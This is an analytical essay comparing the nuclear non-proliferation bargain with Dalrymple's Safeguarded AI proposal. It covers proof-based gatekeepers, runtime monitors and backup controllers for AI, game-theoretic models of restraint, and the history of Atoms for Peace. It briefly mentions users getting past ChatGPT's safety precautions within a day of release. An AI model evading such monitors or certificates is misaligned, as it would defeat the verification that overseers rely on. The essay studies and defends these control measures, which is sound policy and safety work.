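# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Bargain as a Model for Trading Safe AI Benefits for Restraint

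## The nuclear bargain and the AI bargain in outline

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a trade between states. Those that join would get the benefits of advanced AI through systems with a checkable proof of safe behaviour, and in return would give up building general-purpose AI agents that nobody can verify. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes one version in which rival developers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, provided those systems brought large enough benefits, soon enough, to make restraint worthwhile.

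The nuclear bargain dates back to 1953, when President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology under the name Atoms for Peace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 put a similar offer into law. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept access to reactors, fuel and know-how. This exchange is the peaceful-use bargain, which diplomats often call the "grand bargain".

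Both bargains depend on separating the useful part of a technology from the dangerous part. In the nuclear case, physics has always kept that separation incomplete.

### Why reactors and bombs overlap

A reactor and a bomb both run on fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while in a bomb it grows out of control in an instant. The material that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, called fissile material, is either uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 or plutonium. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, describes how each is produced, and in both cases the technologies that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

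Natural uranium contains only 0.72 per cent uranium-235, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually with centrifuges. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that a centrifuge spins so fast that the heavier isotope drifts to the outside, where operators draw it off. The remaining uranium contains a slightly higher share of uranium-235 and is then enriched further. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent. Uranium above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade material starts at about 90 per cent.

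These percentages make reactor fuel look a long way from a bomb. Counting atoms gives a different picture. Suppose a plant starts with 10,000 atoms of natural uranium, 72 of them uranium-235, and loses none of the 72:

| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Uranium-238 atoms left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72% | Natural uranium | 9,928 |
| 5% | Power reactors | 1,368 |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 288 |
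| 60% | Possible in a crude weapon | 48 |
| 90% | Weapons | 8 |

To make power-reactor fuel, the plant removes 8,560 atoms of uranium-238. To go from there to weapons grade, it removes only 1,360 more, so about 86 per cent of the sorting is done while the uranium is still in the civilian range. (Real plants lose some uranium-235, and engineers use a more complicated measure of effort, but most of the work comes early on that measure too.) This is why WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) can describe the step from 60 to 90 per cent as relatively easy. It also explains the importance of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to go from permitted activities to the forbidden capability. The more enriched the uranium a state already holds, the shorter its breakout time.

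The main worry is the enrichment plant rather than the fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that a chain reaction in low-enriched uranium takes so much material that a weapon made from it would be impractical to deliver. A supplier can therefore sell reactor fuel at fairly low risk, but a buyer of centrifuges can use them to make fuel one year and bomb material the next.

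Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone extracts it by reprocessing. Reprocessing has a civilian purpose. Today's power reactors use only about 5 per cent of the energy potential of their fuel, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), and reprocessing recovers material that can be used as fuel again. Yet only a few countries have pursued it, partly because the recovered plutonium can also be used in weapons. The dominant method, PUREX, dissolves spent fuel in nitric acid and separates out the uranium and plutonium. Physics Today's *Reprocessing spent nuclear fuel* notes that weapons programmes and commercial plants have both used it. A chemist who has learned to run the process for a power company has therefore learned most of what a weapons programme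 would need a chemist to know.

Because the technology itself could not separate civilian from military use, states gave part of that job to inspectors. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, which are the inspections, measurements and accounts it uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this arrangement as a precedent for AI and stresses that states make their commitments in the treaty while a separate technical body verifies them. The IAEA can report a violation but has no means of its own to punish one.

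### What a proof about an AI system establishes

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It may search the web, write and run code, send messages, look at the results and try something else. A general agent can do this for a wide range of goals, which makes it dual-use (usable for both civilian and harmful purposes) almost by definition. For example, an agent that can find security holes to fix them can also find them to break in.

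Developers mostly check such agents by testing them, and Dalrymple describes the two standard methods. In an evaluation, testers give the model a finite list of prompts and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Either method can reveal a fault, but neither can show that no fault remains, because users will try things the testers did not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release and that users got round its safety precautions within a day. Under the proposed trade, an agent whose safety rests on tests alone counts as an unverified general agent.

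The alternative is a proof, which requires three components. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple's own design adds a "gatekeeper" that lets the AI act only when such a proof exists.

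One of the paper's simpler cases is an AI that translates a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain classes of security hole. The world model consists of assumptions about what inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. If the proof succeeds, no input within those assumptions can produce a forbidden result, including inputs that no tester thought of. The proof establishes nothing about an attacker with powers that the model left out.

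The model for a self-driving car must cover other drivers, pedestrians, weather and the time of day. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even the specification is hard to write for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, since harm depends on many facts about the listener and people disagree about what counts as harm. Verification is easiest for narrow products and hardest for the general assistants that most people now mean by AI.

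The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. By the paper's calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of one in ten thousand per step gives a guarantee of about 90 per cent, and a rate of one in a thousand gives about 37 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee should state this uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least writes down. That is a fair answer to somebody who prefers testing. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because human auditors may not be able to read a model inside a powerful AI.

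The products of such an AI may be easier to verify than the AI itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a method that distils part of what a system has learned into formally verified code. It compares this to a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one by which they recognise their own mother. The method is attractive for a trade because a country could receive the code without receiving the AI that produced it, much as a supplier can sell reactor fuel without selling centrifuges.

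### Whether the comparison is worth making

Many specialists doubt that nuclear history offers many lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look for such lessons, on subjects from early attempts at control to international strategy, institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics cited in the review object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They also argue that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Finally, they say that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger.

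Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they do not rule out the comparison, because researchers use it for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be much alike. It gives them vocabulary. Theories of deterrence, for example, helped Hendrycks and colleagues formulate "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers discourage any bid for AI dominance by threatening the infrastructure behind it. The comparison also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American scheme of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one of the reviewed studies concludes that an AI plan that locks in one country's lead will look no fairer to its rivals. The history also makes bold ideas easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr put international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt,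 so an international monopoly over compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) can at least be debated seriously. On this view, a mismatch can be informative too, because researchers learn something about AI when they find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for it.

This is a good defence of the uses it covers, but they don't include trading AI benefits for restraint. Supporters of that trade want to adapt a nuclear policy, and Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would require a closer similarity between the nuclear and AI cases. The review is also weaker evidence about policy than about scholarship. Hatz selected works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so the 43 works were unlikely to include any by writers who thought the nuclear record useless for making such recommendations.

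In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy in Washington. Her examples include a congressional advisory commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and US energy secretary Chris Wright, who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

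On command and control, Gibbons starts with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The heads of the leading AI companies also make momentous decisions individually when they release a model. But a launch kills directly and within the hour, while the harm from a release comes later, as other people use the model maliciously at scale. Nothing in the nuclear case really corresponds to the public release of a capability that anybody can use and improve. Gibbons does find the analogy helpful in one respect, as a reminder that leaving so much to one person is dangerous. Members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit the president's power to order a first strike, and some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to make the decision. For AI, she wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats.

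Hatz and Gibbons disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hatz defends learning from mismatches as one use of the analogy, and Gibbons uses it that way too. Her complaint is about people who assume that AI and nuclear technology are alike. Lawfare has published a related criticism of the Manhattan Project framing, arguing that advanced AI will be valuable in countless fields and will not be a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence brings victory. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published a more mixed assessment, which concluded that the technologies differ more than they match and that norms of responsible behaviour are a better aim than locking AI development down, but noted that both a nuclear explosion and a large language model need finite physical inputs. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) focus on the order of work, arguing that governing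 AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Whether this particular trade would work depends on its terms, so judging the analogy as a whole cannot settle it. The same five questions identify the terms in both the nuclear and AI cases.

1. **What is offered?** A supplier of nuclear technology can offer fuel, a reactor or an enrichment plant, at very different risks. An AI supplier can offer a finished program, access to a service, chips, or a trained model that the recipient can run and alter.

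2. **Who gives up what?** Under the NPT most members renounced the bomb while five kept theirs. In Dalrymple's version of the AI trade all the players accept the same restriction, so whoever is ahead gives up the most. Much of what they would give up belongs to companies rather than governments.

3. **How do others check compliance?** Dalrymple and colleagues compare proof certificates with the verification that made several nuclear treaties possible, since rivals can check a certificate without trusting each other. The comparison covers only half the problem. A certificate shows that one system is safe, but it cannot show that its owner has no second, uncertified system in another building. Nuclear inspectors have to worry about undeclared material and plants as well as the declared ones.

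4. **Can the supplier withdraw the benefit?** A reactor needs new fuel, and a supplier can stop sending it. A cloud service can also be cut off, but a verified program, once copied, goes on working. Withdrawal also means little if a comparable AI is free to download, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that rapid progress has already falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might stay out of open circulation.

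5. **What does a violator gain?** A first nuclear weapon, however crude, transforms a state's position, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts this either-or value with that of AI, which rises by degrees. A state that secretly ran a forbidden agent might gain a little or a great deal, depending on how capable the agent was and how long it ran, and the other parties would have to decide how much cheating was enough to end the deal.

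## The Safeguarded AI proposal: verified systems in place of unverified agents

The most developed version of the AI trade comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who posts online as davidad. In 2022 he published an early draft of it, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI that could end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous AI, without posing that danger itself. He would have preferred AIs that people could trust as moral agents, but he feared that companies would build human-level AI before anyone knew how to make it trustworthy.

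His design splits the work of a single general agent among several AI systems. Some AI services build a model of the world from scientific data and help people express what they want. Others make plans and test them inside the model. Narrower systems then carry out the approved plan in short, time-limited tasks. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Kolly and Segerie likened the result to an international organisation rather than a single agent.

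For this to work, scientists must be able to write a model of the world that people fully understand and that is accurate enough to rely on. Someone must also find conditions that would prevent a catastrophe without specifying everything humans value. Kolly and Segerie cite Dalrymple's example of a person who knows nothing about music but can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Finally, software must be able to prove that a plan meets the conditions.

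The draft already included a "bargaining solver", which would calculate what each party stood to gain from each possible plan and choose one that no party could improve for itself without making another worse off. The parties would then decide together whether to go ahead. Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that leaders would join a coalition more readily if they could see how it would leave everyone better off than a race, but only if they believed that even the winner of a race would run a real risk of catastrophe. Under his timetable, an international consortium would be in place by 2029. Kolly and Segerie doubted that the politics would be easy, since somebody would have to decide whether the parties were countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each should have.

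ARIA made Dalrymple a programme director and launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, with a budget of £59 million according to The Next Web (2024). In 2022 Dalrymple had offered participants a say in the plans of one very powerful system. In the programme thesis, which replaced the draft, he instead offered them useful products along the way, such as software for balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or running clinical trials. This change brought the idea much closer to Atoms for Peace.

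### How the gatekeeper works

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to match supply to demand from second to second, and a mistake could black out a city. Dalrymple would start with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) and train several copies for different jobs. The copies that help people write the mathematics stay at roughly human level, while those that search for proofs or run the grid may become far more capable.

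The first job is to build the world model. One copy reads scientific papers and equipment data and proposes equations for power stations, cables, weather and demand. Engineers review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. They enter a probability for an event, such as a cable failing, if they know the odds, and a range of possibilities if they don't. The eventual proof has to hold for every possibility in that range.

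The specification states what must not happen. Dalrymple's example is a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the AI's actions lead to harm for someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. Without that comparison, no grid controller could meet the limit, because storms cause blackouts whoever runs the grid. Engineers cannot settle on their own whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough. Dalrymple leaves such choices to collective deliberation, and under a treaty the members would have to negotiate them.

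Developers then train the controller while another copy searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every starting condition in the agreed set. A failed search may turn up a case in which the controller causes harm, which developers can add to the training. They also reward the controller for being easy to verify.

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a separate program, the proof checker, goes through the argument step by step and rejects it if any step fails. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Mathematicians have traditionally had to rely on each other to check proofs. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. A government that distrusts foreign experts could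 write its own checker and run it on a rival's proof.

If the proof passes, the operator can switch the controller on. Monitoring software compares the grid's behaviour with the world model's predictions, and if they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well, but its guarantee covers more situations. It is needed because turning an AI off can also be dangerous, as it would be in a self-driving car on a motorway.

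Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Their reasons were technical, since it is easier to prove that a system is safe for a month than forever. In a trade between states, a supplier that could refuse to renew the approval would also have some of the leverage of a company selling reactor fuel, provided the recipient could not remove the time limit. The paper lists AI chips with provable time limits among the easier things to build.

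A treaty would also have to define "verified". Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for a person to read. They say that a strong guarantee requires level 8 or above, where the verifier can put a limit on how wrong it might be after a finite amount of work. But Dalrymple's revised ARIA thesis widened the programme to include level 7. A level 7 method would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, but nobody can tell how much it has missed when it stops. This may be a sensible compromise in a research programme, but between rivals it would lead to disputes, because each could claim that the other had stopped too soon.

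### Publishing the checker and guarding the AI

A method for making AI obey any specification would work for harmful specifications too. Dalrymple wrote in the 2024 thesis that the programme's machine-learning work, if it succeeded, would reduce the risk of accidents but also make AI substantially easier to misuse. He wanted a single British organisation to do this work in a secure environment, with strict non-disclosure agreements and measures against leaks of model weights, and to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets.

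The tools for writing world models and checking proofs would be public. Dalrymple hoped that developers in different countries would eventually use them to check certificates from each other's AI systems against international rules. He thought a patchwork of patents would hinder this.

Showing rivals a certificate while hiding the AI behind it is difficult in practice. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, notes in its second thesis (2026) that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question and not another. However, the developer may not want to reveal that system. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without disclosing the information behind it, are a partial solution, but Ammann thinks these methods need further work before they can handle the problem at this scale.

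### When restraint becomes rational

In 2024, Dalrymple hoped that a workable safe path would change rival developers' incentives. His conditions were that the path make the world safe enough for superhuman agents in less than 15 years, and that verified systems meanwhile yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. Mutual restraint would then be a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could gain by changing course alone.

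He supports this with a model of two equally matched players. Each can restrain itself, which means using advanced AI only inside verified systems until the dangerous period is over, or it can race using mainstream methods. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with an AI that behaves as intended, and 0 means an accident that ruins both players. Dalrymple works through a safe path that lasts ten years and yields 16.9 per cent of the full value in the meantime. One player's payoffs are:

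| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player restrains itself | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

He assumes that the mainstream approach ends in an accident half the time, and that if there is no accident, the loser gets 10 per cent of the winner's payoff. If both players race, each has a 25 per cent chance of getting the winner's payoff of 1 and a 25 per cent chance of getting 0.1, for an average of about 0.28. A player that restrains itself while its rival races wins only 5 per cent of the time. In his model, safe designs lead to an accident in 0.6 per cent of cases, and whoever builds one shares the benefits almost equally. If both players restrain themselves, each therefore gets nearly the full value of the safe path.

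If the rival restrains itself, a player gets 0.66 by doing the same and only 0.51 by racing. If the rival races, the player gets 0.28 by racing too and only 0.08 by restraining itself. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other does too.

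If the safe path preserves less than about 51 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing even when its rival holds back, although both would gain from mutual restraint, so a promise will not hold without some penalty for breaking it. Below about 28 per cent, the game becomes deadlock, and the players have nothing to negotiate because both prefer the race to mutual restraint.

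The share of value preserved depends on how long the path takes and what it yields on the way. If it lasts *T* years and yields a fraction *a* of the full value during that time, the share is *a*(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ. Here γ is 1/1.0533, because Dalrymple discounts each year's value by the American interest rate of the time, 5.33 per cent. The final γᵀ is the value of everything that comes after the restriction ends. Applying the formula to the cases in the thesis, and to a permanent restriction, gives:

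| Case | Years of restraint | Yield on the way | Share preserved | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Dalrymple's two limits | 15 | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag hunt |
| Permanent restraint | No end | 51% | 51% | Stag hunt, just |

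Dalrymple's two limits are therefore slightly too generous on his own assumptions. With a yield of 5 per cent the path can last about 14 years, and a 15-year path must yield almost 9 per cent. The thesis's accessible version also describes the chart misleadingly. It gives the stag hunt as 14 years or less and 50 per cent or more, which would exclude Dalrymple's own target of ten years and 16.9 per cent. The 14 years and 50 per cent are roughly where a curved boundary meets the two axes. A path with no interim benefits can last about 13 years, and one that yields 51 per cent can last indefinitely.

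Under the formula, the verified products supply only about 7 of the reward's 66 percentage points in the ten-year case. The other 59 come from the unrestricted AI that the players expect to have afterwards. The NPT is very different, because it never promised its members nuclear weapons after a decade of compliance. For permanent restraint, verified systems would have to yield about half the value of unrestricted AI, ten times Dalrymple's 5 per cent.

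The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as a "minimally confident" figure and did not derive from evidence about AI. On his other assumptions, restraint is stable only when the share of value it preserves is greater than roughly the chance that racing turns out well. The ten-year path meets this condition if the risk of an accident is above about 34 per cent. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent would accept only about two years of restraint for the same yield. For a more patient government, with the 1 per cent discount rate that Dalrymple also considers, a ten-year path preserves 92 per cent of the value, so a risk of about 9 per cent is enough to make restraint stable. Leaders who are very frightened or very patient should therefore find the argument persuasive, but many leaders are not that frightened or patient.

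Even in a stag hunt, each player needs confidence that the other will show restraint. In the ten-year case, a player should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is more than about 57 per cent likely to do the same. In the 13-year case, the threshold is 87 per cent. Certificates can raise that confidence only for declared systems, and the model includes no inspectors to look for undeclared ones. The model also treats the players as equals, so it cannot represent a leader that shares technology with a rival to slow the race.

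### What ARIA changed

In November 2025, ARIA abandoned its plan to fund a dedicated team to train AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to the public tools.

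This made the earlier plan for secrecy largely irrelevant. Dalrymple had wanted a carefully governed British organisation to hold the dangerous part of the technology. After the pivot, he relied on AI companies to develop it under whatever rules they had. He also told ARIA that these companies could use the programme's open-source tools to train their next models. A proof checker is useful for training because it rarely accepts an invalid proof, but the models trained with it may well be unverified general agents.

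In her second thesis, from May 2026, Ammann left out the game theory. She wrote that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on societal resilience instead. This means helping society withstand dangerous AI, starting with software that attackers cannot break into. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

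Resilience has the advantage of not needing anyone else's agreement. A water company with a verified firewall is safer whatever a rival state decides. But resilience does not replace the trade, and in Dalrymple's model it could make the trade harder. If better defences reduce the chance that racing ends in disaster, racing becomes more attractive, and verified systems must preserve more of AI's value to be the better option.

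### What developers can already prove

Proving most software correct used to take far too much work. CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Its proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. But Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

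AI is changing the economics of formal verification. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer reported with some surprise that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone, though it still needed an expert to manage the project. Kleppmann (2025) then argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He reasoned that an AI's tendency to make things up does little damage here, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

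A proof covers only what its specification describes. Suppose an AI proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. A larger input might still crash it, and the program might also give wrong answers without crashing.

Galois's experience is good evidence that AI can do much of the gatekeeper's proof search, at least with an expert to guide it. But verified software cannot serve as a reward for restraint if it is open source, because even a state that has promised nothing can have it. The size of a codebase also limits verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets, and advises investing in other defences that can protect larger ones sooner.

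Meeting the 5 per cent condition could take many applications of the size Ammann looks for, which are worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If unconstrained AI would earn £1 trillion a year, for example, 5 per cent would be £50 billion, or a hundred applications worth £500 million each. Secure software could contribute a good deal, but most of Dalrymple's original examples involve machines, medicines and people.

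These are much harder to verify. Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be tractable. She hopes instead to use certificates like the Lyapunov functions engineers already know. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy until it comes to rest at the bottom, so nobody needs to trace every path to know where it will end up. An AI might find a similar quantity for a grid, and the checker would then confirm that it always falls. ARIA is also funding work on pharmaceutical supply chains, where the mathematics has to describe deliveries and demand as well as code.

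Verifying the neural networks themselves is another obstacle. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Those results covered fairly simple properties, and a grid controller also needs a model of the grid. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A checker could then show that a model does not contradict itself, which is useful to scientists but would not reassure a rival that a system is safe.

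### The cost of modelling the world

Kolly and Segerie thought that the original plan would take so many resources that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work is needed only once, because developers can reuse a good specification and verification method, while they have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI. If AI can produce proofs with few resources, as Kleppmann expects, this reply becomes stronger for the proofs themselves. It would help less with world models and specifications, which people still have to read and approve. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on those parts.

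Dalrymple once estimated that a sufficient model of the world would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible and gave the example of a factory in which AI builds robots. The commenter argued that such a factory seems like the least people would want from advanced AI, but that it is hard to see how anyone could prove it safe. Its designers would have to model the machines, the software, the materials, the workers and whatever the robots did after leaving the building.

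One reply is that a description of the world can be much simpler than the skill of acting in it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess, which fit on a page, with the knowledge needed to play well. People could audit the rules even if they could never follow the player's reasoning. This is a good reason to keep the world model separate from the AI, and it partly answers the worry that a powerful AI's own model would be unreadable. The argument is harder to apply to a factory, because nobody has written down its rules.

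Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and that the proof cover each possibility. This avoids false confidence but makes the system less useful. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car that must be safe in every case has to drive very slowly. Engineers can let it go faster by assuming that pedestrians won't do certain things, but then the guarantee depends on whether that assumption is correct.

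The most convincing physical examples have narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires little more than a list of forbidden sequences and tamper-proof hardware. They also propose an AI that would accept or reject any sequence according to whether it could harm human health. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structure causes disease, including in molecules no biologist has seen.

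## Atoms for Peace: civilian nuclear aid from 1953 to India's test in 1974

The nuclear bargain began with the United States and its allies supplying reactors and training for several years before any international system existed to inspect the reactors. Dalrymple wants the opposite order for AI, with a proof of safety before anyone switches a system on.

### A bank for uranium

Eisenhower announced his plan at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, and he warned that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity in places that lacked it.

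In the speech, published in the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), the donors would make the main sacrifice, since material in the bank would no longer be available for American or Soviet bombs. Eisenhower did not ask the recipients to renounce nuclear weapons. He even presented the lack of inspection as an advantage, because the powers could start with small donations and avoid the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating a worldwide system of control.

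The agency opened in October 1957 as the IAEA, but the bank never became important. In May 1959 the IAEA signed agreements to draw on about 5,000 kg of uranium-235 from the United States, 50 kg from the Soviet Union and 20 kg from Britain, according to a government progress report that the secretary of the US National Security Council circulated with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. The United States had offered 99 per cent of the material, so the scheme could hardly shrink both superpowers' stockpiles. It also lacked customers. In a second report, which Lay circulated in 1960, officials conceded that the IAEA had not become the main custodian and broker of nuclear material. Uranium ore had been scarce in 1953 but was now in surplus, and civilian demand had grown more slowly than they expected.

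### What the United States built instead

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the US Atomic Energy Commission to share civilian technology with countries that accepted its safeguards. Most aid then went through bilateral agreements with Washington. The commission had completed agreements with 22 countries by the end of 1955, according to its *Nineteenth Semiannual Report of the Commission to the Congress, January 1956* (1956). By June 1959, 43 agreements were in force with 41 countries and West Berlin. The number of countries had fallen to 39 by October 1960, after Washington let four agreements lapse to push the recipients towards the IAEA. At the end of 1974 the number was 29, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor.

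A typical agreement covered research, and the recipient might buy a small reactor to produce neutrons for experiments and isotopes for medicine. In 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of such a reactor, up to $350,000, according to minutes in an online archive run by the non-profit ICAAD. By June 1959, 17 American-built research reactors were running abroad and 16 more were under construction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, counts 26 reactor grants by 1962, when the most generous funding ended. About 2,500 foreigners had trained in nuclear science in the United States by October 1960. Washington also declassified so much that by the early 1970s almost all its technical information on peaceful uses of nuclear energy was open to any country.

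Some of the fuel was close to bomb material. An official report in the ICAAD archive describes an offer of highly enriched uranium for research reactors, with up to 8 kg of uranium-235 per load, and negotiations to send Denmark uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The commission would supply such fuel only under an agreement with comprehensive safeguards.

Cheap electricity was much slower to arrive. Western Europe had too much coal, and companies were finding new oil and gas. By early 1961 a joint American-European programme had attracted only one proposal for a nuclear power station. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had also resisted pressure to develop a small power reactor for export because he feared that badly trained operators might blow one up. Many recipients therefore learned to run reactors long before they received the electricity that Eisenhower had advertised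 as the main benefit.

### Why Washington was so generous

American officials believed they could restrain other countries' nuclear programmes better by helping with them than by staying out. A country that relied on American fuel would also have to accept American safeguards. The aid was also a way to win friends in Europe and the developing world before the Soviet Union did. And it helped American companies, which faced competition from Britain and Canada. Washington subsidised enriched fuel for American reactor designs, which according to the NRC eventually outsold foreign designs by two to one.

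Officials thought the sales would slow the spread of weapons because each one tied the buyer to the safeguards system. But competition for sales made it harder to insist on safeguards. In 1960 officials heard reports that Moscow would offer India a large power reactor with "no strings attached". In a paper in the National Security Archive's *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* (1958), Canadian officials had already predicted that suppliers would face growing commercial and political pressure to relax their conditions. Canada was by then building a reactor in India with hardly any conditions.

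### The reactor at Trombay

India does not appear on the 1959 list of American agreements. Its government wanted a nuclear industry that no foreign supplier could control, and its representative at the IAEA led the opposition to safeguards. Canada nevertheless agreed on 28 April 1956 to give India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. According to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India would provide the site, labour and local materials, and use the reactor for peaceful purposes only. The two governments left the fuel arrangements for later. Canada paid $9.5 million of the cost of about $17 million, according to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales.

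The reactor, later named CIRUS, was a version of Canada's NRX. It ran on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant. The reactor also needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In January 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided that selling India heavy water was in the interest of American national security. It approved the sale of 11 short tons at $28 a pound, or about $616,000, in addition to 10 tons it had approved earlier. The contract was to limit the water to India's research reactor programme and forbid its transfer outside Indian jurisdiction. India also promised to use it only in connection with "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither this promise nor the one to Canada defined "peaceful".

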